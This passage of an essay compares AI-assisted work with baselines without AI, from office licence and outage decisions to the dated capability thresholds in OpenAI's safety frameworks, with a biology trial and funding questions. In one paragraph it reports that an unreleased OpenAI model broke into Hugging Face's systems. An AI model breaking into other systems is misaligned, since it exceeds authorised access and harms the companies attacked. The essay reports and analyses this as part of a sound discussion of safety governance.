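An office cannot tell that the tool costs more than it is worth without C. An office that has not yet bought the tool therefore needs to estimate A − C, ideally from a pilot that assigns the tool by lottery.

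Renewal is more complicated, because staff who have used the tool for a year would not immediately score 74 without it. If the office cancels, they start at 66. Suppose they improve steadily to 74 over three months and then stay there. They would average 73 over the year, so cancelling would lower the average score by 11 points, a loss worth £33,000, and save £36,000. If they never recovered, the loss would be £54,000, and the office should renew even though it should not have bought the licence originally. A renewal decision should therefore compare performance with the tool to the staff's performance over the months after they lose it. C gives a rough idea of where their scores might settle, and a long enough withdrawal test would show how fast they get there.

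### Planning for an outage

If the tool fails next Tuesday, experienced users will be doing the work without it, so the office needs U₁ and should compare it with the lowest standard it can accept. C is irrelevant because people who never had the tool will not be doing the work.

Speed may matter more than accuracy. Suppose each of the forty caseworkers checks 12 applications a day with the tool and 8 without it. A three-day outage would leave them 480 applications behind. If overtime then let them check 10% more than usual, they would need ten working days to catch up. The office can find these figures with a short drill, but should repeat it from time to time because skills and caseloads change.

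Some offices don't need to test how well their staff work without AI. If applications can wait three days, the staff can wait for the AI to come back. If the office plans to switch to another supplier's AI, it should test its staff with that AI, and measure unassisted work only if both services could fail together. A hospital has less choice because some patients cannot wait.

### OpenAI's 2021 and 2024 baselines

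Developers of advanced AI publish rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets High and Critical thresholds for these capabilities, and some of the thresholds require a comparison with the past. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

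| Threshold | What OpenAI compares the model with | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | The help novices could get from the tools of 2021 | Results from novices with those tools |
| AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 | A measure of their output in 2024 |
| AI self-improvement, Critical (one of two tests) | The pace of AI progress in 2024 | Dated results from successive models |
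| Cybersecurity, Critical | No earlier level of human performance | Tests of what the model can do |

A model reaches OpenAI's biology threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards making known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that assistance "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". It also uses 2021 as an example in its criteria for choosing which risks to track, which require that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools and without frontier AI (the most advanced models).

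A fixed date prevents the comparison from drifting as people get used to each new model. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises that share to 1.3 times what it was with the previous model. After four models, the share would be about 14%. A developer that compared each model only with the one before might never see an increase that looked alarming.

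But other things have changed since 2021. Suppose better equipment and published instructions would by now have raised the share from 5% to 8% without any AI, and a model raises it to 12%. The share has then risen 7 points since 2021, and the model caused 4 of them. Someone deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know about those 4 points, while someone planning defences against an attack needs to know about the full 12%, whatever caused it.

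The other dated threshold measures how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI's staff almost certainly used AI coding tools in 2024, so the baseline already includes AI assistance and the threshold counts only what AI has added since. Researchers hired later have no 2024 baseline at the company, and those who worked there in 2024 now have more computing power and different projects.

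OpenAI could check the Critical test for self-improvement against old records. The test is whether the company makes a generation's worth of progress, such as from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 pace of about 20 weeks. But the evidence would arrive late, because at four weeks per generation, OpenAI would make about three more generations' worth of progress during three months of confirmation.

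OpenAI does not appear to have published measurements of what novices could do with 2021's tools or what its researchers achieved in 2024. Such a record alone would not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that the biology threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Even with perfect figures for 2021, OpenAI would have to decide how large an increase counts as "meaningful".

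### Later wording, and thresholds without a date

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, keeps the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical threats. Its lowest tier for them uses "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no year, although search engines now include AI. The tiers for loss of control, which also cover self-improvement, drop the 2024 baseline and compare the model with expert humans. OpenAI does not specify whether those experts can use AI. If they can, the standard rises whenever their tools improve.

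OpenAI (2026) published the new document to show how it meets new laws, and said the older *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. That August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No replacement seems to have appeared by late November.

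Astra's case shows that a threshold can work without an unassisted baseline. In September, OpenAI was still using the 2025 wording, under which a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Evaluators can test that directly, and no record of what hackers could do in 2021 would change the result. For self-improvement, a developer could test whether a model can complete a specified research project alone. Such tests work less well for biology, where the worry is how much a model helps a person, which depends on what the person could do without it.

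A developer that lacks a baseline can also err on the side of caution. OpenAI says in its May document that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This caution protects the public without a measurement, but it can impose safeguards on a harmless model.

Google DeepMind (2025) has a comparable set of rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it updated with sharper threshold definitions in September 2025 and more capability levels in April 2026. Under the September 2025 rules, a model reaches one of the thresholds if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates", with no year specified. If progress ran at a pace of 1 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026, the 2026 pace would be double that of 2024 but only 1.6 times the average of the previous two years. The longer AI speeds up research, the more of that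 speed-up an undated baseline can include. OpenAI's fixed year avoids this problem but requires evidence from 2024.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows a comparison with the present. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. This makes some sense, because withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But if every developer compared itself with the others, they could all relax their safeguards while the total risk kept rising. The 2021 baseline would at least show how far the risk had risen.

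### A biology trial with a group that had no AI

Researchers can still collect evidence for such a threshold. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had the internet but no AI models. The trial measured whether participants could complete a core set of biology tasks in a laboratory, which is closer to the risk in question than a written test. AI made no significant difference, but few people in either group completed the whole set, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

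Arranging a group without AI was easier here than in METR's studies of software developers. The participants were beginners, so they weren't used to doing laboratory work with AI and had little skill to lose. Even if they used chatbots for other things, their results were probably close to C. Researchers can also supervise a laboratory more easily than someone's home office.

The trial does not match OpenAI's threshold exactly, because the control group used the internet of 2025 and the threshold's baseline is the tools of 2021. If newer websites and videos helped the control group, the trial would understate how much the AI helped relative to that baseline. The result also applies only to models that are now well over a year old. Researchers could compare people using newer models with the old control group if they kept the tasks, the training and the type of participant the same, but people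 recruited in different years may still differ. A fresh control group would be better, but a trial like this is too slow to repeat for every release.

### Who has reason to pay?

A single buyer often has little to gain from a good baseline. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the grants office's tool is worth only £30,000 a year, £6,000 less than it costs, and otherwise it is clearly worth having. Over a three-year contract, even a perfect study would save the office an average of only 0.3 × £6,000 × 3 = £5,400. At £20 an hour, the staff time for the shorter test alone would cost about £9,000. But if ten similar offices were considering the same tool, their combined expected saving would be £54,000, which makes the study worth doing. Since no single office has reason to pay for it, a government department or a group of buyers could share the cost.

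The vendor has the money and would gain from a good result, but can choose a flattering comparator. It could accurately report that scores fall by 18 points when the tool goes down, which sounds better than a true effect of 10 points. Managers who chose the tool may not want to learn that it was a mistake, and those who dislike it may want an unfavorable comparison. It helps if they agree on the comparator before anyone sees the results.

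AI developers have more at stake. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned run of one type of training on hold. Monitoring its models required roughly 20% more computing on top of the work being monitored. A developer that must take such measures only after someone proves that a model is dangerous has little reason to look for proof. It has good reason to fund a baseline if it must keep the measures in place until it can show that the model is below the threshold.

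US medical regulation already works this way for some products, requiring the makers of certain image-analysis software to run reader studies. But these studies evaluate the product, so they don't give a hospital a record of its own radiologists' skill. The UK government's guidance on documenting business as usual is only advice, as was the US aviation regulator's alert about manual flying.

Laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to disclose how they assess risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI itself defined the framework's risk tiers and chose 2021 as the comparison year. A regulator could also ask developers to publish the measurements behind any dated baseline, or to explain how they apply the threshold without such measurements.

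Whoever pays for AI-assisted work can also require evidence. Medicare paid extra for computer-aided detection for years without requiring clinics to show that it found more cancers. But Medicare pays for some treatments of uncertain benefit only if patients take part in a study, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development. If it set the same condition for a new AI tool, its payments could fund a comparison of results with and without the tool while some clinics were still not using it.
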